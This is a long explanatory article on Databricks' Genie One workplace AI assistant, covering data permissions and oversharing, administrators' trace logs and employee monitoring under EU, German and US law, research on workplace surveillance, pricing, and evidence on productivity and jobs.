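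Genie Ontology's snippets normally follow the permissions of the data they came from, but Databricks makes snippets from external knowledge sources, such as Power BI, available to every user in the account. This is harmless for most definitions, but it would be awkward for one that defined an "at-risk employee" as someone who has missed two sales targets.

Managers who build Genie Agents can see more. An agent's author can see the questions people have asked it on a monitoring page, and since September Databricks has let authors summarise up to six months of this activity. If the company has turned on sharing, a beta feature from June also shows authors prompts and responses that began in Genie's general chat. The agent's managers can then see new conversations unless the user makes them private.

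When the bakery's sales manager types a question into Genie One, Genie passes it to a sales agent that her director built. The director may be able to read her question, even though she may not know the agent exists.

### When permissions are too broad

Genie can apply every permission correctly and still show employees information they shouldn't see. Suppose that in 2022 someone at the bakery saved a salary spreadsheet in a Google Drive folder open to the whole company. Nobody noticed because nobody had a reason to look there. Once Genie can search the drive, a new employee who asks what regional managers earn may get the answer, with a link to the file.

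She always had access to the spreadsheet, but she would have had to know where it was. Many companies have unintentionally relied on files being hard to find. If a company has 50,000 shared files and has set the wrong permissions on one in 500, a hundred files are exposed, and a good search tool will find the interesting ones first.

Other workplace search products have the same problem. In *Connect Google Drive to Rovo*, Atlassian, which makes Jira and Confluence, advises administrators to review their Drive permissions before connecting Drive to Rovo, its search tool. Microsoft published guidance on oversharing for its Copilot assistant in 2024, after customers found that Copilot exposed poorly protected documents.

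Dashboards can also expose data that their charts don't show. For example, an author may chart average pay by department from a dataset that includes each person's salary. Microsoft warns that Genie can use sensitive rows and columns in the dataset even if no chart displays them, so the author has to remove the individual salaries from the dataset itself.

Genie can also combine facts that reveal little separately. A colleague's shared calendar might show that she is away every Tuesday afternoon, and a message in an open channel might mention the clinic near the office. If someone asked why a project was late, the assistant could connect the two and suggest that she is having medical treatment. No permission setting on either source would prevent this.

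An always-on version would make old permission mistakes more urgent to fix, because it looks for relevant material without being asked. The bakery should therefore clean up its permissions before switching it on. This work is dull and never ends, because employees create new folders every week.

### Slides that carry their own data

Artifacts, such as Genie One's slide decks, store a snapshot of their data. Databricks says that anyone who can view an artifact sees that data, even without access to the source tables. Viewers can also ask Genie about the data behind a chart or number.

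A sales director who has permission to see his team's bonuses might ask for a deck on the quarter's results, including each member's sales and bonus. If he shares the deck with the team, everyone can see everyone else's bonus, although Unity Catalog would have blocked them from getting those figures directly. Tightening the permissions on the bonus table afterwards won't remove the figures from an existing snapshot.

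Unlike Databricks, Snowflake filters a shared artifact by the data permissions of the teammate who opens it, according to Snowflake (2026). But a conversation shared in Snowflake's product is also a static snapshot, so the two companies differ less than the artifacts alone suggest.

Snapshots are useful because everyone in a board meeting needs to see the same figures. Companies have emailed slides containing confidential numbers for decades, but Genie makes these slides much quicker to produce, and their author may not realise that the protection on the tables no longer applies to the copied figures.

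### What administrators can log

Companies that use Databricks already had several kinds of records of employees' Genie use before November. Microsoft gives sample audit log queries that list the email address of each person who asked for a review of a Genie answer. For Genie Code, it describes a table with the time of each request and the user's email, and a sample dashboard that tracks how many people use the product.

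These records show that someone used Genie, but not everything they asked it. When a customer asked for the text of users' questions across Genie One, Databricks employee Lu Wang replied that the standard system tables held billing, audit events and SQL history, but not a complete record of each message.

Genie One's new traces are step-by-step records of its work. Databricks' *Monitor all AI activity using the unified trace table* explains that they include prompts, responses and tool calls. If the sales manager asks Genie to find a buyer's complaint in her email, the trace could contain her question, the search and the answer, which may quote the message. Her colleagues still can't search her mailbox, but someone with access to the traces could read what Genie found in it.

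Before this happens, an account admin must turn on Unity Gateway's beta features. A metastore admin, who controls the company's Unity Catalog at the highest level, must create the trace table, and a workspace admin must turn on tracing for Genie One. The person who created the table owns it and is the only one who can read it by default, but other metastore admins can give themselves access.

The owner can also let other people query the table, which a company could easily get wrong. Without a row filter, anyone with that permission sees everyone's traces. Databricks recommends adding a filter before granting access, but its sample filter sorts readers by the service they run and does not separate one employee's traces from another's. A company can write a stricter filter, or give most readers access only to a second copy of the table with personal details removed.

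Databricks also leaves the customer to decide how long to keep the traces. If the customer sets no limit, the table grows indefinitely. A casual question an employee asks in November 2026 could still be there when they come up for promotion in 2030.

| Record | The employee | Colleagues and managers | Administrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chats in Genie One | Can read her own | Can read them if she shares a link | Can collect prompts and answers as traces |
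| Questions passed to a Genie Agent | Can read her own | The agent's managers may read them if sharing is on | Can collect them as traces |
| Saved memories | Can read and delete them | Cannot see them | May see one if Genie repeats it in a traced answer |
| Email and private messages | Can search them with her own login | Cannot search them through her login | May see passages that Genie quotes in a trace |
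| Artifacts | Can read her own | Can read all the stored data once she shares one | Can limit the feature by turning the preview off |

Databricks says administrators can also use the account settings to control who may read conversation data. An employee who wants to know how private her chats are will therefore have to ask her company. Databricks doesn't mention any notice that would tell her when tracing is on.

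### Could an employer use the records to judge people?

Monitoring individual employees would be technically easy. The trace table identifies who made each request, and Databricks lists reviewing a particular user's AI activity among the table's ordinary uses. An administrator could count each employee's questions, see who works at eleven at night, or ask an AI model to pick out people who seem confused about their jobs.

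Genie can also analyse work that employees do without it. Tickets show how quickly someone closes complaints, and meeting transcripts show who promised what. Managers can ask Genie One about any of these records they have permission to read.

Databricks' guidance on Genie's chats, connectors, ontology and traces neither offers employee evaluation as a feature nor prohibits it. Each customer's binding rules are in its contract with Databricks, and an employer or works council should ask for the contract to state clearly whether Genie may be used to evaluate employees. The companies whose models Genie uses also have rules. For example, OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibit automating high-stakes employment decisions without human review. That would still allow a manager to ask Genie to rank employees and then make the decision himself.

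Ghodsi's own use of Genie shows that this is close to ordinary management. In an article published under Сизов's name, he said that people can maintain stable relationships with only about 150 others, a figure known as Dunbar's number. He therefore recommends agents such as Genie to anyone with more employees than that.

He has a point, since a chief executive who never hears about failed pitches can't fix what caused them. But a summary of a failed pitch usually also describes what a salesperson did wrong. The salesperson may not know the summary exists, and so has no chance to add, for example, that the customer had already signed with a competitor.

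Such records are also a poor measure of performance. Work that leaves a trail, such as closing tickets, looks larger than work that doesn't, such as calming an angry customer by phone. Someone who asks Genie many basic questions may be incompetent, new, or unusually careful. And Genie can get the facts wrong, which matters more when the answer affects someone's pay.

### When an assistant becomes an evaluator

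The same software can do both jobs, so they are best told apart by who gets the answer and what that person does with it. The table gives invented requests from the bakery.

| Request or use | What Genie is doing |
|---|---|
| A salesperson asks why her own pitch failed | Helping her with her work |
| The director asks why the bakery lost the supermarket | Analysing the business, though the answer may expose the salesperson |
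| The director asks which salespeople lose the most pitches | Evaluating individuals |
| The personnel department uses the ranking to set bonuses | Evaluating individuals, with direct consequences for their pay |

The second request is the difficult one. The director has a legitimate reason to ask, and nothing in his wording singles anyone out. But if he saves the answer and brings it up at the salesperson's annual review, it becomes part of an evaluation months after Genie wrote it. A company can't prevent that with a technical setting, so it needs a rule about what managers may use, and employees need to know the rule.

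### European law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, already covers Genie's records of employees. The employer is normally the controller, the party that decides why and how to use personal data, and Databricks processes the data on the employer's behalf. The employer must have a legal basis for using the data, tell employees what it collects and collect no more than it needs. It can rarely rely safely on consent, because an employee can't easily refuse her boss.

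The GDPR's rules on purpose and storage matter most for companies that turn on tracing. An employer that collects traces to find faults and security problems can't simply reuse them for performance reviews, because a new purpose must be compatible with the original one or have its own legal basis. The employer also can't keep personal data longer than it needs to, so storing traces indefinitely is hard to justify. Employees can ask for a copy of their personal data, which would generally include traces of their own chats.

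Dr. Datenschutz's *KI-Agenten und Datenschutz*, an article on a German data protection blog, notes that agents act independently and combine data sources, and advises companies to document what an agent can access and who is responsible for it. Most employers that track individual employees' use of Genie would probably also have to carry out a formal impact assessment first, because systematic monitoring and employees' weaker position are both recognised signs of high risk.

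The GDPR restricts decisions that software makes alone if they seriously affect someone. An employer can't avoid this just by having a manager approve the decision. In the SCHUFA case of December 2023, about a German credit-scoring company, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can count as an automated decision when someone else relies heavily on it. If Genie ranked employees and a manager always followed the ranking, the same rule might apply.

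In 2020 the data protection authority in Hamburg fined the clothing company H&M about €35 million for misusing staff records at a service centre in Nuremberg. Team leaders had talked to employees returning from holiday or sick leave and recorded details of their illnesses and family problems. Up to 50 managers could read some of the notes, and the company used them, along with performance assessments, to make decisions about people's jobs. The practice came to light in 2019, when a configuration error opened the notes to the whole company for several hours. Genie wasn't involved, but an assistant that could search all of the company's files would have found the notes within seconds.

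The EU's AI Act adds rules for particular uses of AI. It came into force on 1 August 2024, according to *Künstliche Intelligenz*, a page by BayLDA, Bavaria's data protection authority for private companies. The Act's duties begin in stages. It classes AI systems as high-risk if they are intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour, or to make decisions about promotion and dismissal. Employers that use such a system must assign competent people to oversee it, keep its logs for at least six months, and inform the affected workers and their representatives before using it.

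These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but EU legislators postponed them that year to 2 December 2027 as part of a package known as the digital omnibus. As of December 2026, an employer in the EU that evaluates staff with AI has to follow the GDPR and national employment law, but not yet the Act's high-risk rules.

Databricks markets Genie as a general assistant, so it is probably not high-risk in itself. But a customer that makes a system high-risk by changing its intended purpose takes on the legal duties of a provider, which normally fall on the maker. A bakery that set up Genie to score its salespeople could become responsible for technical documentation and risk management that it has no means of producing. This change of purpose is the clearest legal distinction between using Genie as an assistant and using it as an evaluator, although one director's occasional questions would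 be harder to classify.

Since February 2025, the Act has banned employers from using AI to infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines limit the ban to inferences from biometric data, such as faces and voices, so it doesn't cover an AI system that judges an employee's mood from the wording of her Slack messages.

### Works councils in Germany

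German employees have an additional protection through the works council, a body they elect to represent them in dealings with their employer. Section 87 of the Works Constitution Act gives the council a right of co-determination, so the employer needs its agreement before introducing technical systems designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance.

The Federal Labour Court has long read "designed" to cover any system capable of monitoring people, whether or not the employer intends to monitor them. In 2022 the court applied this reading to Microsoft's Office 365, whose records an employer could use to follow what staff do. Genie One, with its logs and optional traces, would almost certainly meet the same test, even if the employer promised never to look at them.

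In January 2024, Hamburg's labour court rejected a works council's attempt to stop employees from using ChatGPT. The employees used private accounts in a web browser, so their employer had no access to the records. By contrast, the employer runs Genie and can keep records of its use.

If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation committee decides. Usually they sign a works agreement. For Genie, the agreement could forbid using traces in performance reviews, limit storage to 30 days and require a works council member to be present when anyone searches an individual's records. A company without a works council can't make such an agreement. Employees can elect a council in workplaces with at least five permanent staff, but many small companies have none.

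### State laws in the United States

American employers have far more freedom, and most state monitoring laws require them only to tell employees. Since May 2022, New York has required private employers that monitor email, phone calls or internet use to give new employees written notice and get a signed or electronic acknowledgment. Connecticut and Delaware have similar laws. None of these laws stops an employer from using monitoring data in a performance review.

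California goes further. Since 2023, employees of larger businesses have been able to ask for the personal information their employer holds about them. From 1 January 2027, businesses will also have to notify employees before using automated technology for significant employment decisions, such as promotion, pay or dismissal. Employees will have the right to know how the technology was used and, with exceptions, to opt out. These rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, so they would not apply to a decision by a manager who understands Genie's analysis, has the authority to overrule it and considers other evidence.

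Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell employees when they use AI in decisions such as promotion, discipline and dismissal. It also bans uses of AI that have a discriminatory effect. A ranking based on how quickly people answer messages could have such an effect if it penalised employees with disabilities, even if the employer didn't intend it.

### What monitoring does to people's work

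Researchers were studying electronic monitoring long before AI assistants, mostly call recording, keystroke counts and cameras. *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (Ravid and colleagues, 2022) combined 94 samples with more than 23,000 people. It found no evidence that monitoring improved performance, but found that it increased stress. Workers' attitudes were better where the monitoring was open and less invasive.

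Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) found much the same in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance, and counterproductive work behavior*, using 70 samples, many of which probably overlap with Ravid's. Monitoring had almost no correlation with performance (−0.01) and weak correlations with stress (0.11) and job satisfaction (−0.10). Squaring a correlation gives the share of the differences between people that it accounts for, so monitoring accounted for about 1% of the differences in stress. This small average effect can still hide large effects on some people.

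In a 2023 American Psychological Association poll of about 2,500 American workers, 56% of those monitored by their employers said they typically felt tense or stressed at work, compared with 40% of the others. This doesn't prove that monitoring caused the stress, since employers may monitor stressful jobs, such as call-centre work, more closely.

Holland, Cooper and Hecker (2015) analysed a survey of 500 Australian employees in *Electronic monitoring and surveillance in the workplace*. More monitoring was associated with less trust in management among manual workers, but not among other employees. That is mildly reassuring for office workers, but the survey dates from 2012, before employers could ask an AI model to read a year of someone's messages.

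Two experiments help explain why monitoring workers may not benefit employers. In *The Transparency Paradox* (2012), Bernstein used curtains to hide some production lines at a Chinese phone factory from managers. Output on those lines rose by 10 to 15%, partly because workers felt free to try better methods that broke the official rules. Thiel and colleagues (Harvard Business Review, 2022) gave 200 American employees tasks in which they could cheat and told half that they were under electronic surveillance. Those who thought they were being watched cheated more, apparently because they felt less responsible for their conduct.

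Bernstein's result suggests that Genie could be less useful if employees think they are being watched. An assistant helps most when people ask it naive questions and admit what they don't understand. If the sales manager suspects that her director reads the traces, she will ask safer questions or take the awkward ones to a private chatbot, where the bakery's data has less protection.

The purpose of the monitoring also seems to matter. *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy and increased resistance* (Schlund and Zitek, 2024) reports four experiments with about 1,200 participants. In two of them, people did worse at coming up with ideas when an algorithm monitored them than when a person did. In the largest, 814 people imagined working in a call centre. They objected less to algorithmic monitoring when it was meant to help them improve than when it was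 meant to evaluate them. Imagined reactions are weaker evidence than real ones, but this is almost exactly the difference between an assistant that helps workers and a tool that managers use to evaluate them.

### The case for keeping records

Employers have good reasons to log what an agent does. If Genie tells the production team to bake 300 loaves too few, the bakery needs to find out whether the manager asked for the wrong thing, a table failed to load, or someone hid an instruction in an email. The log may be the only way to tell, and it could clear the manager of a mistake that Genie made. A bank or an insurer may also have to show a regulator how it arrived at a figure.

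Monitoring can improve results when it has a narrow target. *Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2015) studied 392 American restaurants that adopted software to detect theft by staff. Because they adopted it at different times, the researchers could compare restaurants that had it with those that didn't yet. Theft fell, and an early version of the study estimated that revenue rose by about 7%, far more than the stolen money could explain. The servers seem to have put more effort into selling once stealing became risky.

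Theft from a till is much easier to define than poor performance in an office, so the result may not carry over to Genie. It does suggest that employers get the most from records when they look for something specific. To investigate faults and attacks, a company needs to keep traces for a few weeks and let a small number of people read them. It doesn't need to give line managers access, and it loses little by keeping them out, because there is only weak evidence that watching office workers makes them work better.

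## What does Genie cost, and does it pay for itself?

Until 31 January 2027, Databricks lets employees use Genie One without charging their company for the AI models behind it. After that, its published terms suggest it will charge by use, with about $10 of free use per person each month. At those prices, even a heavy user would cover the bill by saving about an hour a month, as long as the hour goes into something useful. Trials of similar assistants have found larger time savings, but studies of pay records and company results have found much less benefit.

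### What Databricks charges for

Makers of office software usually charge per seat, a fixed monthly fee for each person with access. Microsoft charged companies $30 a month per person when it released Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2023. When Databricks launched Genie One in June, it promised to charge no per-seat fee and to bill only for use beyond a free $10 per person each month.

Databricks measures Genie use in Databricks units (DBUs). Each person gets 150 free DBUs a month, worth $10.50 in the US East region, or 7 cents each, according to the product's web page, *Genie*. How many DBUs a job uses depends on how much work the language models do.

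Databricks began charging on 8 July 2026 for Genie Code, its agent for data specialists. Databricks' *Monitor and understand your Genie cost* gives the terms that apply until the end of January:

| Who or what uses Genie | Charge until 31 January 2027 |
|---|---|
| An employee using Genie One or a Genie Agent | None |
| An employee using Genie Code | None for the first 150 DBUs a month, then 25% off |
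| Software using Genie through an automated account | Every unit, with no free allowance |

These terms cover only the language models. When Genie queries a database, Databricks bills for the computing power separately, even if Genie itself is free. A query costs the same whoever writes it, but a manager who can get an answer in a minute will probably ask more questions than she did when she had to go through an analyst.

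Costs have already surprised at least one customer. In *Genie gave me a surprise gift*, a post on Databricks' community forum, ChineseHunk reported easily spending about $100 in three or four days after the July change. That would be roughly $600 in a working month. The post mentions Genie Agents, which employees can now use for free, so some of the money may have gone to Genie Code, an automated account or the database. The poster asked Databricks to show database and model costs separately, which suggests the bill didn't make clear what caused the charges.

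### Who pays for work in the background

Companies can give software its own account, which Databricks calls a service principal. If the bakery built its own ordering app that queried Genie every night, the app might use one. Since 24 September, Databricks has billed these accounts at its standard price.

In Genie Code, Databricks counts a scheduled run towards the usage limit of the employee who set it up, and the run fails if she has already reached that limit. Genie One's scheduled tasks will probably follow the same rule once the free period ends.

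Databricks' billing documentation doesn't mention the always-on version. If its background work counts as the employee's own use, the $10.50 allowance may not cover much of it. An agent that checked a manager's sources once an hour, day and night, would make 720 checks in 30 days. The allowance would cover them all only if each check cost less than about 1.5 cents. At 10 cents a check, she would use $72 a month before asking any questions. If Databricks ran the agent through an automated account instead, the company would pay for all of it.

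Checking only during office hours would cut the cost by about 70%, and a cheaper model could do the first pass. But the manager can't reduce the cost by asking fewer questions, because Genie checks without being asked. A company considering the always-on version should find out how often it checks and who can change that.

### An example with 1,000 employees

Suppose a company has 1,000 employees and Databricks charges for each employee's use beyond the first $10 a month. If 100 employees use $60 worth each and the other 900 use $5 worth each, the company pays $50 for each of the 100 heavy users, or $5,000 a month.

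If the company could pool the allowances, it would pay much less. Its employees use $10,500 worth in total, and 1,000 allowances of $10 would cover all but $500 of that. At the exact US East value of $10.50 per person, the allowances would cover everything.

Databricks describes the allowance as per-user and doesn't mention pooling, so $5,000 is the figure to plan for. According to Databricks' *Genie cost and budgets FAQ*, the allowance resets on the first of every month. The 900 light users would therefore lose $4,500 of unused credit each month while their colleagues incurred charges.

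If all of this use were in Genie Code, the company would pay $3,750 today because of the 25% discount. If it were all in Genie One, the company would pay nothing until February. At Microsoft's original price, 1,000 Copilot seats would have cost $30,000. Paying by use is therefore a good deal for a company where most people need the assistant only occasionally, but the bill is harder to predict.

The lopsided pattern in the example is realistic. Databricks' *Genie consumption guide* reports that a small fraction of users account for most of the spending at the company's customers. One reason is that some people give Genie much bigger jobs than others, such as building a data pipeline instead of correcting a typo.

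Long chats also cost more than they appear to because Genie Code resends the earlier conversation to the model with each message. If every message and reply added the same amount of text, a 20-message chat would send 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 portions of text, while four chats of five messages would send 60. The real difference is smaller because Genie Code reuses some of its earlier processing and shortens long chats. Databricks still recommends starting a new chat for each task.

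### Setting limits

Administrators can limit spending by person, by group or for the whole company. Databricks' *Manage budgets and cost controls for Genie* gives the example of a group of employees who share $5,000 a month. Most can spend up to $100 each, but "power users" can spend $300. If 17 power users reached their limit, they would use up the whole $5,000, and the rest of the group would lose paid access too if the administrator had chosen to block further use.

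Databricks therefore advises customers to use the shared limit for warnings and to block people only when they reach their individual limits. Its consumption guide gives the same advice in one place, but in another it suggests blocking everyone at 100% of the shared limit. Neither limit is an exact cap, because Databricks estimates spending as it happens and lets requests in progress finish. The limits also exclude the cost of running database queries.

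A blocking limit can stop an always-on assistant without the user noticing. If the sales manager's budget runs out on the 24th, an empty inbox could mean either that nothing needs her attention or that Genie has stopped checking. She should get a clear notice when the budget runs out.

Databricks recommends monitoring Genie use for 30 days before setting individual limits. A trial of Genie One before February won't produce a bill, but customers can estimate one from the free use that Databricks records. The estimate will be too low if they later switch on an assistant that works all day.

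### How much time would cover the bill?

If a heavy user costs her company $60 an hour, her $50 Genie bill equals the cost of 50 minutes of her time. If she works 160 hours a month, Genie needs to save her about 0.5% of that time to pay for itself.

The software charge may be the smallest part of the cost. If an office worker spends five minutes each working day reading an inbox of suggestions, she spends about 105 minutes a month, and that time is worth twice the monthly charge for her use of the software. A specialist who spends half her time maintaining definitions would add about $4,800 a month, nearly as much as the whole company's bill in the example. Mistakes also cost money. If Genie wrongly told the production team to bake 300 fewer loaves, and the bakery could have sold them for $3 each, the bakery would lose $900 in sales, as much as 18 heavy users cost in a month.

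Even so, Genie wouldn't have to save much time to pay for itself. The main uncertainty is whether the company benefits from that time. It pays the employee's salary whether or not she finishes early, so 50 saved minutes are worth $50 to it only if she does something equally valuable with them, or if it eventually pays for fewer hours. If she spends them on unnecessary emails, the company pays for Genie on top of her salary and gets nothing extra in return.

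### "A 10x better CEO"

Ghodsi, whose company sells Genie, told Oreskovic that it had "basically made me a 10x better CEO than I was a year ago". He didn't explain how he measured this, and it is hard to see how anyone could, because a chief executive makes a few large decisions whose results may take years to appear.

His claim may still reflect a real benefit. A chief executive has to keep up with more scattered information than almost anyone else in a company, and has staff who can correct a bad summary. An assistant could therefore be far more useful to Ghodsi than to someone who handles invoices.

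People are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In an experiment in early 2025, METR had 16 experienced programmers complete 246 tasks, some with AI tools and some without. They took 19% longer with AI but believed afterwards it had made them 20% faster. AI tools have improved a lot since then, so the 19% figure is out of date, but there is less reason to think people have become better at estimating their own speed.

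The customers that Databricks quoted in June were also enthusiastic, but they gave no measured savings, such as how long a job took before and after Genie. Albertsons, an American supermarket chain, said Genie made complex data easier for its merchants to explore. Uplight, which makes software for energy companies, praised the "speed, confidence, and creativity" it gave teams. Executives at the shoe retailer Foot Locker said it was "transforming how we lead". All of these comments predate the always-on version.

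Measuring a modest gain takes more people than most customers would expect. A common rule of thumb for a trial with two equal groups is

n = 16 × (σ/δ)²

n is the number of people in each group, σ is how much individuals normally differ (the standard deviation), and δ is the average gain the trial should be able to detect. If employees' output typically differs by 30% and Genie raises it by 5%, each group needs 16 × 36 = 576 people. A company needs fewer people if it has good records of each person's earlier work, but a bakery with ten salespeople will have to rely on larger trials elsewhere.

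### Trials of office assistants

Microsoft ran one of the largest trials between September 2023 and October 2024, with 7,137 workers at 66 firms. Half of them, chosen at random, received Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into their email, documents and meetings. According to *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), workers who used it in more than half of the weeks spent 3.6 fewer hours a week on email, a drop of 31%. They also finished documents moderately faster.

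The average across everyone who received Copilot, including people who ignored it, was 1.3 hours a week. An employer can't make everyone a regular user, so this lower figure is the better one to use. At $60 an hour, 1.3 hours a week comes to about $340 a month per person.

*Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), a companion paper that appears to cover an earlier stage of the same trial, reports a smaller saving. Among more than 6,000 workers at 56 firms, those who used Copilot spent half an hour less per week reading email and finished documents 12% faster. They replied to as many conversations as their colleagues did, and somewhat sooner, so they weren't just ignoring their email. The two papers probably define email time and regular use differently. Even half an hour a week is worth about $130 a month, more than twice the heavy user's bill.

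Neither paper found a significant change in time spent in meetings, although workers often used Copilot to summarise them. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* concludes that the assistant mostly changed what workers could change by themselves. The sales manager can answer her email faster without consulting anyone, but she can't cancel the Monday meeting unless her colleagues agree that a summary will do. Genie's priority inbox might help settle some decisions before the meeting, but only if the people who hold the meeting trust it.

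The trial was randomized, which makes it much better evidence than a testimonial, even though Microsoft was testing its own product. It also measured activity from software records instead of asking people how they felt. But those records don't show whether the firms sold more or made better decisions. Today's AI models are also far stronger than those of 2024, and Copilot was built mainly around a person's documents and messages, while Genie is meant to be strongest with company data.

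British civil servants tested Copilot in two further studies. In a cross-government trial of 20,000 staff, published in June 2025, users estimated that they saved 26 minutes a day. The Department for Business and Trade gave out 1,000 licences for its own three-month trial. It found that people liked Copilot and wrote summaries faster with it, but found no evidence that the saved time had made the department more productive. In observed tasks, users analysed data in Excel more slowly and less accurately than colleagues without Copilot. Genie is built to analyse data, so a customer shouldn't assume that gains on email will extend to that work.

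The clearest gains have come from work that is easy to count. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,179 customer-support agents as their company gradually introduced an assistant that suggested replies. With the assistant, agents resolved 14% more problems per hour. New and less skilled agents improved by 34%, while the most experienced barely changed. The assistant had apparently learned the best agents' methods from their conversations and passed them on. Genie Ontology could help new employees in a similar way if it gave them the definitions and sources that experienced analysts use.

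Support agents also had a queue of waiting customers, so they could use any time they saved right away. An office manager has no such queue, which may be why office trials find time savings more easily than extra output. Similarly, Oreskovic writes in Fortune that AI has become indispensable in programming, but companies are still experimenting with it elsewhere, where the return is "not as clear-cut".

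### The optimists' case

Some optimists think counting saved minutes misses the point. In *Databricks & the Future of the Firm*, Horowitz and McGuiness (2026) expect two changes in office work. Companies will be able to describe a task and have agents do it, and employees will be able to act on a problem without waiting for information and permission to pass through layers of management. They sum up the likely result as "Everyone is a *manager*." Ben Horowitz cofounded Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in Databricks.

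The second change could be worth far more than faster email. Today, when the supermarket cuts its order, the bakery's sales manager might wait two days for an analyst's figures and then ask her director whether she may offer a discount. Genie could give her the figures in a minute. If the director also let her decide on discounts of up to 5%, she could ring the buyer that afternoon and perhaps keep the order and the customer, even though she would save very little working time.

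Only half of this improvement comes from Genie. The rest depends on the director giving up some authority, which he may not want to do, especially after seeing Genie get a figure wrong. Horowitz and McGuiness acknowledge that everything depends on whether organisations can adapt, which they call "a big if". Microsoft's trial supports their caution, since the habits that stayed the same were the ones people had to change together.

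Economic history also gives the optimists some support. American factories began using electric motors in the 1880s, but many owners just replaced the steam engine with one large motor. The biggest gains came decades later, when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work. Companies may now be at a similar early stage with AI, using it to replace old reports without changing how they work. If so, trials that give people an assistant without reorganising the company will underestimate the assistant's eventual value.

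Horowitz and McGuiness also point out that agents now send Databricks more queries than people do, and launch more than 17 million databases a day. They write that three years ago every interaction involved a human. Companies have adopted agents quickly, but that isn't evidence that the agents pay for themselves, because each query also costs the customer money.

### The sceptics' case

Sceptics argue that an assistant affects only a small part of most jobs. If the sales manager spends a tenth of her week finding figures and Genie halves that time, she saves 5% of her week. Even if Genie found every figure instantly, she would save only 10%.

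The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu applied the same logic to the whole American economy in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He multiplied the share of the economy's work that AI could affect (about 20%) by the share of that work where using AI would be profitable within ten years (23%) and by the average cost saving on those tasks (about 14.4%).

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066

On this estimate, AI would raise productivity by about 0.66% in total over ten years. The formula is reasonable, but its inputs are out of date. The 23% came from a study of computer vision, and the estimate of which tasks AI could affect dates from 2023, before agents could handle jobs lasting many hours. If AI could affect half of all work, do 80% of that profitably and cut its cost by 30%, the formula would give a gain of 12%. It also leaves out gains from reorganising a company, which Horowitz and McGuiness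 care about most.

Another objection is that AI can shift work onto colleagues instead of removing it. In September 2025, researchers at Stanford and the coaching company BetterUp surveyed 1,150 American office workers about polished but useless AI-generated work, which the researchers called "workslop". About 40% said they had received some in the previous month, and that each case took nearly two hours to deal with. The survey relied on people's memories of an irritating event, so the two hours may be too high. But the risk applies to any tool that makes documents easy to produce. If the sales manager saves an hour by having Genie make a slide deck, but seven colleagues each spend ten extra minutes working out what it means, the bakery loses ten minutes overall.

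Few company-wide results from AI had appeared by early 2026. *Firm Data on AI*, by Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues (2026), reports a survey of almost 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of their firms used AI, but more than 80% reported no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. The executives expected productivity to rise by 1.4% and employment to fall by 0.7% over the next three years. Executives may not notice a gain of 1 or 2%, and many firms had only recently begun using agents, so the survey is better evidence against a large effect than against a small one.

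### More output, free time or fewer jobs?

When a worker saves an hour, she can produce more or go home earlier, but she could also lose her job if enough colleagues save an hour too. Customer support provides good evidence of extra output. The evidence of more free time is weaker, since people often fill the saved time with work. Ranganathan and Ye followed an American technology company with about 200 employees for eight months and described the results in Harvard Business Review in February 2026. Employees who used AI worked faster, took on tasks that others used to do, and let work spread into breaks and evenings, often without being asked. A study of one company can't show how common this is, but an assistant that shows people new suggestions all day could easily have the same effect.

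*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 workers in Denmark to government records of their pay and hours up to 2024. The workers came from 11 occupations, including accountants, marketers and office clerks. Chatbot users reported saving about 3% of their time, but neither their earnings nor their recorded hours had changed measurably, and the study ruled out average effects larger than 1%. The data predate the agents of 2026, so they don't show whether those agents have had a larger effect.

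American payroll data give more reason to worry about jobs, at least for young people. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used records covering millions of workers from ADP, the country's largest payroll company. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13% since late 2022 relative to less exposed occupations. Older workers in the most exposed occupations saw no such fall, and pay in those occupations changed little.

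AI may not explain the whole decline. Technology companies had overhired during the pandemic, and interest rates rose sharply in 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared. The researchers tried to account for this by comparing workers within the same firm, and the decline remained. It was concentrated in jobs where people mostly used AI to automate tasks, and didn't appear in jobs where AI mainly assisted them. The data record who had a job but not which tools the employer had bought, so they can't show what happens when a particular company adopts an assistant.

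The employee most at risk from Genie may be a junior analyst who never uses it. Junior analysts spend much of their time answering routine questions from managers, such as how many customers ordered last month. If the bakery's managers can get those answers from Genie, the company may keep its senior analyst to maintain the definitions but not replace the junior one when he leaves. That would save far more than 50 minutes a month, but nobody at the bakery would be learning to do the senior analyst's job.

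## Why are AI companies competing for office workers?

AI companies have largely won over programmers, but they need far more revenue than programmers can bring them. Office workers are the biggest group of likely customers left. On 10 November 2026, the day before Databricks announced the always-on Genie, Anthropic launched a set of office products. It sold shares to the public the following week.

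Programmers were easier to win over than other office workers because an agent can run and test the code it writes. According to Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI*, companies adopted Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, because it can reason through the many steps of making software. Some of these companies have already cut back because of the cost.

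Selling only to programmers also wouldn't bring in enough revenue. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) cites a warning from the consultancy Bain & Company that AI will need $2 trillion in annual revenue by 2030 to justify its spending on computing. If the world has 35 million professional programmers who cost their employers an average of $50,000 a year, their total cost is $1.75 trillion. AI companies would then fall short of Bain's figure even if employers paid them as much as they now spend on programmers.

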